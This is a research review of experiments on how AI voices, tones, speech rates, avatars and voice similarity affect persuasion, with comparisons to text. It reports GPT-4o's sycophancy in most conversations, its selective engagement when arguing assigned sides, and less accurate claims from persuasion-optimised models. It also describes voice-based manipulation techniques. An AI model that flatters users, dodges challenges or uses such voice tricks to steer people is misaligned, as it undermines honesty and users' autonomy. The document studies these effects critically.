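Other experiments have produced conflicting results even for product recommendations. Voorveld and Araujo, in *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, gave 180 people a scenario in which an assistant made a recommendation through a smart speaker, through a phone's voice or as text on the phone's screen. Text was the most persuasive, and the smart speaker raised the most concern about security. *Effects of voice assistant recommendations on consumer behaviour* reports two experiments in which spoken recommendations were more effective than written ones.

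In those two experiments, the written recommendations were online consumer reviews, while the spoken ones came from a virtual assistant. People who preferred the spoken version might have trusted the assistant more than they trusted strangers on a shopping site. If so, the difference between the two groups is partly due to who gave the advice, and it could appear even if both sources gave their advice in writing.

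The purpose of the message may matter too. Voice helped when the AI answered questions about bones, nosebleeds or travel, where it had nothing obvious to gain. It did not help when the assistant named brands of pasta ingredients, and it hurt when a company wanted personal details. This pattern roughly fits the Persuasion Knowledge Model, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that purpose is only a plausible explanation. Testing it would require the same voice to give the same advice with and without a commission.

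Cho, Molina and Wang found in *The Effects of Modality, Device, and Task Differences on Perceived Human Likeness* (2019) that voice made an assistant seem more human than text did, and that this improved attitudes towards the assistant for practical tasks but not for enjoyable ones. Ischen and colleagues found that voice made their assistant seem less human. The task could explain some of the disagreement, since Ischen and colleagues say they don't know whether their participants saw choosing a recipe as practical or enjoyable. The browser voice they used could explain more of it, if Schroeder and Epley are right about the importance of lively intonation.

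Robotic speech can't explain all the results, because the voices in the credibility experiments were also synthetic. But all of these voices read fixed lines, and none could slow down or soften in response to the listener. A negative result for Google Translate or Xander is therefore weak evidence about GPT-Live. A positive result for an older voice carries over somewhat better, if the benefit came from sounding human and newer voices sound more convincingly human.

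The comparison also depends on whether people see a transcript. *Believing Anthropomorphism* added a voice to the text, so it measured the effect of getting both, while the smart-speaker experiments replaced the text with a voice. The recipe experiment tested speech with and without a transcript, and people recognized an average of 2.66 brands with the transcript and 1.61 without it. Someone using a voice assistant on a phone can often read the words too, but someone talking to a kitchen speaker or answering a telephone call cannot, so evidence from one setting may not apply to the other.

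Listeners and readers may also spend different amounts of time on the same words. A 100-word answer takes about 40 seconds to hear, but a reader might skim it in 15 seconds or spend a minute on a difficult sentence. If listeners find the answer more convincing, the cause may be the voice or the extra time they spent on the argument. An experimenter could separate the two effects by displaying the text at the speed of speech. Chatbots already show their replies a few words at a time, though usually much faster than people talk.

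Finally, most of these messages were very short. A recipe, a greeting or a two-sentence fact leaves little time for a voice to build rapport or for a listener to lose track. Such messages also leave out the abilities that make language models persuasive in text, such as answering a person's particular objection with relevant facts. The large experiments in this group used prepared answers, so they can't show whether a voice would make an AI more or less persuasive in a real argument. Moore and colleagues did use a live language model, but their text and audio groups were too small to detect a modest difference. A much larger four-week trial randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, but it was designed to study loneliness and emotional dependence and didn't test whether the AI could change anyone's mind.

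## Experiments in which AI argues politics aloud

Researchers have also run large experiments in which a speaking AI argues about politics and responds to what people say, rather than reading out a prepared answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report on the model that replaced ChatGPT's chain of speech programs, describes an early one. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid swaying a close election. Participants either listened to a political audio clip or had a spoken conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI then measured how much their hypothetical party preference had changed.

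GPT-4o's clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human clips, and its conversations 65 per cent of the effect of human conversations. Each percentage has its own human baseline, so GPT-4o's clips weren't necessarily more persuasive than its conversations. If human clips had moved opinion by 4 points and human conversations by 8, for example, GPT-4o's clips would have moved it by 3.1 points and its conversations by 5.2.

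The effects had almost disappeared a week later. OpenAI reports that 0.8 per cent remained for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI clips. Participants heard clips arguing the other side only after they had completed the follow-up survey, so the debriefing can't explain the fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial shift from text conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. But that experiment measured agreement with statements about particular policies. Party preference is more a matter of identity, and people may return to it quickly whatever the medium.

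### Why OpenAI's two ratings don't compare voice with text

At the time, OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of its new models against thresholds it had set in advance. It rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk and its text as medium risk, just over the threshold. OpenAI tested the two in different ways, so the ratings don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive when it spoke.

| | Text test | Voice test |
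|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | Articles and chatbot conversations | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human competition | Articles by professional writers | Audio clips and live conversations |
| Outcome | Opinions on selected political topics | Hypothetical party preference |
| Result | AI ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall | AI at 78 and 65 per cent of the human effect |
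| Rating | Borderline medium | Low |

Party preference is probably harder to change than an opinion on one topic, and a live human is probably harder to beat than an article. Both differences would make the voice look weaker even if GPT-4o had used the same words in speech and text. The text test also gave the AI twelve chances to come out ahead, and it could have won some of them by luck. To compare voice and text properly, researchers would have needed to show some participants the voice model's words on a screen and ask everyone the same questions afterwards.

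OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, so the ratings are mainly of historical interest. Outside testers had raised the concern that false claims might be more persuasive in an emotive or emphatic voice. The test didn't resolve this, because comparing an AI with human speakers doesn't show how much its tone of voice contributes.

### Phone calls from an AI

In 2025, researchers at Brigham Young University and Purdue University had AI agents telephone about 4,300 American adults. They published the results in *PNAS* in 2026. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defense and the same three about aid to the poor: whether the spending did more harm than good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it made democracy stronger (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls*). The researchers combined the answers into one score for each issue, then randomly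 assigned each person a topic and a male or female AI voice.

The calls lasted two or three minutes, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study. The system transcribed what the person said, passed the text to GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. People knew they would be talking to an AI, although it did not introduce itself as one.

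Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. About 2,150 people heard each, which was enough to reliably detect a difference of about 2 points on a 100-point scale, or 1 point if people's first answers strongly predicted their later ones. Any overall effect of the caller's apparent gender in calls like these is therefore probably small.

The evidence is weaker for particular combinations of voice and argument. *The Sound of Persuasion*, an earlier summary of the same study, reported "important penalties" for female voices that took positions contradicting gender stereotypes. Век's account of the published version describes a small loss of persuasiveness, which came from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing. Splitting 4,300 people by topic, position and voice leaves roughly 540 in each group, and comparing many such groups is likely to turn up some differences by chance.

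On average, people's attitudes moved towards the AI's side after the calls. Век doesn't report the size of the shift or mention a control group. Without one, some of the movement could be extreme answers drifting back towards the middle, as they usually do. The comparison between male and female voices doesn't have this problem, because the drift should be about the same in both groups.

People changed their views more on defense than on aid to the poor. Researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference can't be due to more persuadable people choosing defense. It's still unclear why the topic mattered. People may know less about defense budgets, or GPT-4o may have had better arguments about them. Women also tended to change their views more than men did, but researchers can't randomly assign gender, so the cause could be something else that differs between men and women.

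The study also can't show whether the back-and-forth of a live call made a difference. Six of the same researchers had tested this in text. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found conversation more persuasive, but only by about three points, a difference that a smaller experiment could easily miss. If Argyle and colleagues are right and the gap is negligible, a recorded message might do nearly as well as an AI caller.

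### Ten minutes on feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, gave the AI more time and did not tell it to persuade anyone. They asked 616 people in the UK to place their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Three groups then talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. For one group, the researchers told it to maintain, if tenable, that feminism had not gone far enough. For another, they told it to maintain, if tenable, that feminism had gone too far, and for the third they gave it no position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views, so that the comparison would exclude the effect of putting an opinion into words.

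Frantzi and colleagues call this set-up full-duplex because people could interrupt the AI. GPT-4o wrote each reply as text and a separate program read it aloud, so the set-up did not use a full-duplex voice model like GPT-Live.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Effect on opinion (0 to 10 scale) | Conversations in which it introduced new evidence | Conversations in which it engaged with the person's reasons |
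|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% | 85% |
| No position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% | 74% |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% | 52% |

GPT-4o with no assigned position shifted people's views about as much as it did when it argued that feminism had gone too far. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that its training left it leaning towards "not far enough". They acknowledge that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer, and that people may have felt pressure to sound supportive of feminism. That pressure could be stronger after ten minutes of conversation than after a short recording made alone, in which case comparison with the control group would not fully remove its effect. Having a neutral human interview some participants would help separate these explanations.

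GPT-4o also argued differently depending on which side it took. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of 92 per cent of people who already agreed but only 25 per cent of those who disagreed. It changed the subject in 55 per cent of these conversations, compared with 21 to 27 per cent of the others. The position that GPT-4o defended with more evidence and more direct answers also moved people further. This suggests that the content of an argument matters in speech, but a comparison of two positions on one topic is weak evidence.

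Frantzi and colleagues also looked at sycophancy, which they define as reinforcing someone's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it. GPT-4o did this in 98 per cent of conversations when it had no position and in 87 per cent when it had one. People whose conversations were sycophantic felt more positive afterwards, thought the AI agreed with them more and rated it more persuasive, but they did not change their opinions any more than others did.

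This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, so there was little to compare the rest with. The estimated effect on opinion was −0.05, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44. That range includes effects as large as those of two of the three sets of instructions. GPT-4o was also not randomly assigned to flatter some people and challenge others, so it may have flattered people most when they were least likely to change their minds.

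People in all three groups rated GPT-4o about equally persuasive, even though it changed one group's opinions two and a half times as much as the others'. Asking people to rate a voice assistant's persuasiveness is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after.

Frantzi and colleagues worry that if one conversation can do this, daily use could have a substantial cumulative effect. Evidence from text suggests otherwise, at least for political views. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was 1 percentage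 point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. The same limit would apply to a voice assistant, since most people don't spend ten minutes a day discussing one political issue with it.

### The missing text group

These three studies show that AI can change political opinions by speaking, at least for a short time. They do not show whether speech is more persuasive than text, because no participants read the AI's side of the argument. Frantzi and colleagues' largest effect is equivalent to 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, but the same conversation in text might have had a larger or smaller effect.

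Moore and colleagues included both a text group and an audio group in their study of how beliefs change over several turns of conversation. GPT-5 argued aloud with 24 people over four turns, and they moved further towards its position than people in the control group did (p = 0.002). This is good evidence that the spoken version worked, but very weak evidence about how it compares with text, partly because the groups were so small.

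The researchers recruited some of their groups at different times and filled them by quota, so they warn against reading much into differences between groups. Even a large gap between text and audio could reflect who took part. They also limited each audio clip to 30 seconds, about 75 words at an ordinary speaking pace, so the audio results cover only short spoken turns.

Comparing results across studies doesn't solve the problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, text AI moved opinions by about 14 points, about four more than GPT-4o did aloud on feminism. But the text models had instructions to persuade people with information, the topics were different, and some of the text models were much newer. Any of these differences could produce the gap.

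### Whether the facts survive being spoken

The text experiments suggest what a voice would have to preserve to persuade as well as text does. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 707 political issues, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. David Rand, one of its researchers, told The Good Men Project that the most effective ways to make a model more persuasive were to have it pack its arguments with facts and to train it specifically to persuade. The model most heavily optimized for persuasion moved opponents of its position by 25 percentage points. More persuasive models were also less accurate, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing factual claims eventually runs out of true ones.

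*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the average AI. ChatGPT-4o was one of the six AI models, so the 65 per cent result from 2024 is not a good guide to how GPT-4o compares with humans in general.

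Most of the AI's effect faded, though more slowly than in OpenAI's voice test. Five to ten months later, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 under the limits on length and speed that eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. People also rated the restricted AI as more human-like, by 7.5 points out of 100, although it was less persuasive. If the same is true of speech, a voice that makes an AI seem human will not make up for lost information.

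It is hard for an AI to say as much in speech as in text. The unrestricted text AI wrote roughly 1,900 words over about 6.5 replies, in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Reading those words aloud would take nearly 13 minutes, leaving the other person little time to speak. Frantzi and colleagues' conversations averaged 1,310 words, including the participants' words, in just over ten minutes. A three-minute telephone call has room for about 450 words from both sides combined, the length of one and a half of the text AI's replies.

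A spoken AI could compensate by being more concise. The unrestricted text AI made about one checkable claim every 50 words, while the restricted one made one every 30. A voice assistant that spoke for half of a 14-minute conversation would say 1,050 words. It would make about 20 claims at one every 50 words and 35 at one every 30, which is nearly as many as the unrestricted text AI made.

If the 4.2-point gap between the restricted and unrestricted AI is due entirely to the restricted AI making fewer claims, and each doubling of claims has the same effect, making 20 claims instead of 37 would reduce persuasion by about 2 points. A warm voice would have to add at least that much to make up for the loss. At one claim every 12 seconds, the loss would be very small, but listeners would have to take in each new claim at that pace with no chance to reread it.

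The text experiments don't establish why the number of claims matters, so it's unclear whether listeners need to take in every claim. If each fact persuades a little, listeners who miss half of them should be less persuaded. If a long list works mainly because it is more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, a voice assistant could ask what that person cares about and use fewer facts. People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, so a listener could be impressed by a stream of statistics without remembering any of them.

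The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, so accuracy may matter less than one would hope. People were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up, even in text, where they could reread every sentence. In Gaiser and Utz's experiments with short factual answers, people found false answers more credible when they heard them than when they read them. A spoken AI may therefore make fewer claims than a written one, but its listeners may be less likely to notice the false ones.

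## Experiments that change how the voice sounds

Experiments on speech and text may disagree partly because they used different voices. Other experiments kept the words the same and changed only how the AI sounded. *The Sound of Persuasion* found that the voice's apparent gender made no overall difference to persuasion, but other properties may matter more. Most of these experiments had no text group, so they compare voices only with each other.

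### How human the voice sounds

*Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making* (Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva, 2024) tested whether a natural-sounding voice makes an option more appealing. Each of the 73 participants chose between two meals four times. In each pair, one meal was described by "Joey", an older Amazon voice, and the other by a neural voice, which imitates a human speaker much more closely. The researchers varied which voice described which meal between participants, so the recipes can't explain the result.

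People more often chose the meals presented in the neural voice (p = 0.033), a difference the researchers describe as small to medium. Participants then rated seven possible influences on their choices, and the way the assistant presented the meals ranked lowest on average, so they may not have noticed that the voice influenced them.

Joey also spoke much more slowly, at 100 words a minute compared with 150 and 180 for the two neural voices, and a separate group of listeners found Joey harder to understand. Participants may simply have chosen the meal they heard more clearly. The result is also statistically weaker than it looks, because the test seems to have counted each person twice, once for the meals they chose in a neural voice and once for those they chose in Joey's. Counting each person once would raise the p-value to about 0.07, just above the usual threshold. Most assistants also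 speak in only one voice, so users can't compare voices side by side as these participants did.

People can prefer talking to a voice that sounds less human. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, took 120 short replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff and had six commercial speech systems read the same words. Listeners heard two versions of each reply over a simulated phone line. Half the listeners picked which version sounded more like a real person, and the other half picked which they would rather talk to.

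When one version came from an actor, listeners picked the synthetic voice as more human only 19 per cent of the time, but they preferred it 36 per cent of the time. They preferred one system, Cartesia's, about as often as the actors (49 per cent), even though it sounded less human than they did. The two questions also ranked some systems differently:

| System | Chance of beating an average system on human-likeness | Chance of beating an average system on preference |
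|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

ElevenLabs' gain could be due to chance, but the other three changes were statistically significant. The researchers point out that a voice can sound perfectly human and still put customers off, as a bored employee's does.

Voices from the same company differed from each other about three-quarters as much as the companies' systems did. This is a problem for any experiment that uses one voice to represent voice in general, as the recipe experiment did with Xander. Girard and colleagues did not ask anyone to follow advice, so their study can't show whether the preferred voices are also more persuasive.

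### Smiling, friendly and urgent voices

People can hear a smile in a voice. In *If your device could smile* (2020), Ilaria Torre's team had people play an investment game with a virtual agent. In games of this kind, a player decides how much to entrust to a partner, who may or may not return a fair share. Players trusted the agent more when its voice had a smile in it, even after it had proved untrustworthy. The game measured trust through what people did, as well as what they thought of the voice. This lasting effect is more worrying than a good first impression would be, because experience of the agent's behavior should have made its tone of voice matter less.

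Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) later tested advice instead of investment in *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*. They asked visitors at a Dublin museum to rank objects by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon. A virtual character recommended a different order, and the visitors then ranked the objects again. The character smiled with its face, its voice, both or neither. In exploratory analyses, people reacted differently to a smile in both channels than to a smile in only one, so a cheerful voice may have a different effect when a face goes with it. The researchers also suggest that a smile before an agent acts lets people hope it will cooperate, but a smile just after it has cheated may count against it.

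A tone that helps to sell something may do harm when the listener wants facts. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 36 Chinese participants used a simulated shop and a question-answering service. A synthetic female voice spoke Mandarin, either neutrally or in one of several styles. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much they intended to buy and how much they trusted the answers, some of which were false.

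| Tone | Intention to buy: neutral voice | Intention to buy: with the tone | Trust in answers: neutral voice | Trust in answers: with the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3.12 | 3.76 | 4.97 | 5.20 |
| Friendly | 2.88 | 3.23 | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| Urgent | 3.50 | 3.74 | 4.78 | 3.85 |

One participant said that an overly friendly voice answering questions resembled a sales pitch, as the Persuasion Knowledge Model predicts. Exaggerated urgency backfired in the shop too, reducing the intention to buy to 3.24. Another participant described developing "a sense of resistance" as the urgency grew, much as reactance theory would suggest.

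The losses of trust are easier to believe than the gains in sales. Overall, buying intention did not differ significantly between the neutral, moderate and exaggerated voices in statistical tests. The emotional tone also had inconsistent effects on trust, raising it slightly in one question-answering task and lowering it from 4.41 to 3.47 in another. Nobody in the simulated shop spent their own money, whereas a customer on a real sales call would.

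### Emphasis, pitch and pace

Speakers usually stress whatever is new to the listener. If a customer has just asked about zoom, a salesperson who says "this one has a ten-times zoom" will stress "ten". Many synthetic voices stress words without regard to what the listener already knows. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters by having 212 people talk with an agent that recommended a camera. The agent used text, a standard synthetic voice or a voice that stressed words according to what the user already knew.

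People who heard the voice with matched emphasis viewed the brand more positively than people who read the text. They also found the agent more human-like and its advice more personal, and these two impressions statistically accounted for the difference in attitude. But in the recipe experiment, the voice had seemed less human than text. Voorveld and colleagues conclude that synthetic speech must reach a certain quality before people perceive it as more human-like, and that well-placed emphasis can raise it to that quality.

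This is some of the best evidence that a good voice can persuade better than text, but it doesn't establish that emphasis was the reason. That depends on how the matched voice compared with the standard one, and the abstract reports only the matched voice's advantage over text. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 70 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. A smaller benefit from emphasis could easily have gone undetected. The study also measured attitudes to a brand, not purchases.

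Slowing down a single word is another way to stress it. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) changed the pace of the words "Accept" and "Decline" in spoken requests for permission to use personal data. Across two preregistered studies with 343 and 594 people, this shifted decisions towards acceptance. The researchers describe the effect as less controllable than they had predicted, so a designer could not rely on it to steer people towards a chosen answer. People were also less likely to accept a spoken request than a written one, which the researchers attribute to the mental demands of listening. A company that wants more data might gain more by putting its request on a screen than by manipulating a spoken one.

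Zhang and colleagues report a far larger effect for an "authoritative" voice, which was lower and slower than the neutral one. With the neutral voice, people chose the targeted product 2.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 35.3 per cent with a moderately authoritative voice and 61.7 per cent with an exaggerated one, which the paper reports as a 2,028 per cent increase. But one choice out of 34 would give 2.9 per cent, and a second person choosing the product with the neutral voice would have cut the reported increase by more than half.

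The rise of 59 percentage points would still be enormous, but something other than the authoritative tone could explain it. If the voice used the special tone only for the targeted product, that product would have stood out whatever the tone was. The authoritative voice also differed from the neutral one in several ways, so the experiment can't separate the effects of pitch and pace. A similar jump, from 22.7 to 77.3 per cent, occurred when people chose between pieces of information, but the exaggerated version didn't increase it further.

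A smaller experiment with a more natural task found no effect on behavior. In *Persuasive Synthetic Speech*, Dubiel, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues (2020) trained one synthetic voice on recordings of professional debaters and another on audiobooks. Twenty-six people each booked four flights through an assistant that used one of the voices. Whichever flight they picked, the assistant suggested reconsidering and gave a reason, such as a newspaper report of a possible strike at the airline.

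People rated the debater's voice as more truthful and more involved than the audiobook voice, but listeners switched flights on 21 of 52 occasions with each. The voices may still differ in effectiveness, because with so few choices the true difference could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

The debater's voice was slower, at about 200 words a minute compared with 244, and its pitch varied less. This was surprising because earlier research had linked fast, varied speech with persuasion. In interviews, participants suggested that slower speech gave them more time to decide. Girard and colleagues' listeners tended to prefer faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, but they were judging only a sentence or two and had nothing to decide. Research cited in the meal experiment puts the best pace for remembering information at around 180 words a minute. Joey may have been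 too slow and the audiobook voice too fast, which could explain why faster speech did better in one study and slower speech in the other.

### Voices that resemble the listener

An assistant that hears its user speak could, in principle, copy aspects of the user's voice. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher, led a study of whether this would make the assistant more persuasive. Hyun's team compared voices by timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume (University of Cincinnati, *UC research*, 2026).

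The team first analyzed more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television program in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Entrepreneurs were more persuasive when they sounded more like the investors. The team then analyzed over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Because these pitches had no single listener, the team measured how close each speaker's voice was to an average voice. Campaigns did better when the speaker's voice was closer to average, by hundreds of dollars per contributor according to the university.

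These results involve real money, but the speakers were human and nobody assigned their voices at random. Entrepreneurs who sound like an investor may also share that investor's accent or background. Hyun's team therefore ran four experiments with advertisements, in which people trusted similar-sounding speakers more. The university gives no effect sizes for these experiments.

Hyun told Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) that the effect of timbre remained after the team had controlled for gender and pitch, and that timbre matters most when listeners have no other way to evaluate what they are hearing. The AI voices in the experiments resembled the participants' voices but did not match them exactly, so the evidence so far doesn't show how an exact clone would do. A clone could do better, or it could do much worse because it might seem creepy, especially if people learned that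 a company was using a familiar voice to persuade them.

Criminals use cloned voices to impersonate people. Nautilus describes a California woman who wired $5,400 to a man who claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, who was actually at work. He played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice. A sales assistant that sounded a little like its customer would not have to impersonate anyone.

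Similarity between the voice's personality and the listener's may also matter. Nass and Lee (2001), in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, had introverts and extroverts listen to book reviews on a bookselling website, read in an obviously synthetic voice that sounded either introverted or extroverted. People preferred the voice that matched their own personality, and thought better of the reviews and the reviewer when they heard it. If this carries over to what people buy, an extroverted voice might make half the audience more likely to buy and the other half less likely, and an experiment that ignored personality would show no overall effect.

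### Responding to the listener's mood

Speech models can respond to a user's mood in two ways. One is to add another program to the older chain of transcriber, language model and speech synthesizer. This program estimates the user's emotion from the sound of their voice and adds a label such as "angry" to the transcript. The language model uses the label when it writes the reply, and it can also instruct the synthesizer to sound calm or cheerful.

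A single network such as GPT-4o doesn't need the label. It converts short slices of sound into numbers that can represent both words and tone, and it generates its own speech in the same form, so its delivery can depend directly on how the user sounded. If the training data contain many conversations in which people answered a sad voice gently, the model can learn to do the same without an explicit rule.

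A company can easily change how its AI assistant sounds by adding a sentence to its instructions. In *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) had 22 voices from Google and OpenAI read the same 105 words politely and casually. All 11 Google voices and 8 of the 11 OpenAI voices spoke significantly more slowly in the polite version, although the instructions did not mention speed. One Google voice took an average of 48 seconds when polite and 33 when casual.

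Recognizing the mood is harder. For *Reading the Mood Behind Words*, Jeong, Na and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality character on the first design and tested it with 30 Korean students. The students read out scripted sentences, most of them emotionally neutral, while acting happy, sad or angry. The system identified 92 per cent of the happy sentences and 95 per cent of the sad ones, but only 19 per cent of the angry ones. The researchers suspect it missed the anger because its emotion recognizer was trained on English speech. A sales assistant with that weakness could keep sounding cheerful to a customer who was losing patience.

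Even so, 28 of the 30 students preferred the character that received the emotion labels to one that received only the transcript. They felt more rapport with it and found it more human-like. The labels changed the character's words, for example by adding sympathetic phrases, but not its voice. The result therefore supports responding to emotion in words, but it is still unclear whether a matching tone of voice helps.

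Jeong and colleagues did not measure persuasion. In the other experiments on how a voice sounds, the AI did not adjust its tone to the listener's emotions. Voorveld and colleagues' camera adviser came closest, but it adapted to people's knowledge rather than their feelings. These studies therefore don't show whether an AI becomes more persuasive when it changes its tone because someone sounds hesitant or annoyed.

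To test whether fitting the tone to a listener's mood has an effect, an experiment could keep the words the same and have the AI choose its tone to suit each person in one group. Each person in a second group would hear the tones chosen for someone in the first. Both groups would hear equally warm speech, but only the first would hear speech that fitted their own mood. This would be a better test than comparing an adaptive voice with a neutral one, because the adaptive voice might just be warmer on average.

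## Experiments with faces and avatars

A talking avatar usually differs from a chatbot in having both a voice and a face. To find out what the face adds, an experimenter has to give two groups the same words in the same voice and show the speaker to only one group. Schroeder and Epley's job-applicant experiment did this with human speakers and found almost no benefit from the face.

Software designers were already giving programs faces in the 1990s. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) reviewed 46 studies that compared an interface with a human-like figure to one without, and combined 25 of them statistically. Adding a face explained about 2.5 per cent of the variance in the results. If the groups were equal in size, that is a standardized effect of about 0.32, or 8 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

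That would be a large effect for persuasion, but the figure averages outcomes ranging from questionnaire ratings to memory tests. The effects on people's ratings and interview answers were significantly larger than the effects on behavior, such as how well they performed a task. Some of the avatars may also have added a voice to a text-only interface, in which case the face doesn't account for the whole effect.

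Yee and colleagues also found that adding a figure had a larger effect than making it behave more realistically, so a designer might get most of the benefit from a simple face. Reliably detecting an effect size of 0.32 takes about 150 people per group, and many later experiments with avatars had far fewer.

### Language models with a talking face

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 576 Americans choose between products in a simulated shop twice. Between the two rounds, some spoke with an avatar of a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Others typed to a chatbot, and a control group had no conversation. The conversations were about sustainability and lasted at least five minutes. All four avatars moved people towards sustainable products more than the chatbot did, and none did significantly better than the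 others.

The unnamed woman is the best match for the chatbot, because both had a neutral personality, the same facts and instructions to keep their turns short. But people heard her and spoke to her aloud, so her face, her voice or speaking aloud could explain the advantage.

It is also surprising that the chatbot had practically no effect. The avatars' lead over it (coefficients of 0.398 to 0.604) was almost identical to their lead over no conversation at all (0.401 to 0.609). Text AI persuades largely by supplying facts, but in this experiment every version of the AI could make one comparison between refills and other packaging and otherwise gave figures only when someone asked for them. A chatbot free to cite evidence might have closed much of the gap.

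The shop was simulated, so no one made real purchases, and attitudes changed less than choices did. Only the whale avatar significantly improved people's environmental attitudes compared with the control group. About two months later, 287 people returned, and those assigned to the whale still chose more sustainable products than the control group. But the design included another session with the same avatar in between, so this lasting effect can't be attributed to a single conversation.

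Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, came closer to isolating the effect of the face by including a group that heard the AI but didn't see it. Their 92 participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI version of themselves from decades in the future. It appeared as text, a voice or a photorealistic, artificially aged face that moved in time with its speech. A control group talked with a neutral voice chatbot. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future selves than the control did. The future self became more vivid by 0.86 points with text, 0.88 with voice and 1.08 with the avatar, but the differences between formats were not significant.

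The researchers conclude that the benefits don't depend on modality. But with about 23 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a useful advantage for the face. The researchers also argue that how compelling a conversation feels matters more than its format, because people who found it more persuasive felt more connected to their future selves (a correlation of 0.39). But the feeling of connection may have caused the higher ratings, since people moved by a conversation will probably call it persuasive.

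In an even smaller comparison, *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked ten people with psychological training to play distressed young people and talk to a support agent. They rated their trust in the agent at 7.05 on average when it appeared as a virtual human and 7.5 when it was only a voice. With ten participants, that gap is very weak evidence that people trust the voice alone more.

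Showing text with an avatar may increase trust more than giving the avatar a professional uniform. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), people watched videos of a medical avatar that ran on a language model. The written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most to their trust, and the avatar's hospital uniform contributed least. The researchers suggest that the text helped when the audio was unclear. People trusted the avatar less when they imagined being the patient than when they imagined being a relative.

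### What people tell a face

People may talk about more personal subjects with an avatar than with a text chatbot, but this may be because they are speaking aloud rather than because the avatar has a face. In the future-self experiment, 52.6 per cent of the text conversation was about careers, while people who spoke aloud spent more of their conversation reflecting on their lives. Such reflection made up 31.1 per cent of the conversation with the voice and 26.0 per cent with the avatar.

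*The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) studied companion chatbots whose users could help generate an avatar. Those who did talked more about personal matters and less about the AI as a system, and conversations about the system had the lowest rapport. The researchers suggest that creating the avatar led people to treat the exchange as a social encounter instead of a product test. If so, a ready-made avatar might not have the same effect.

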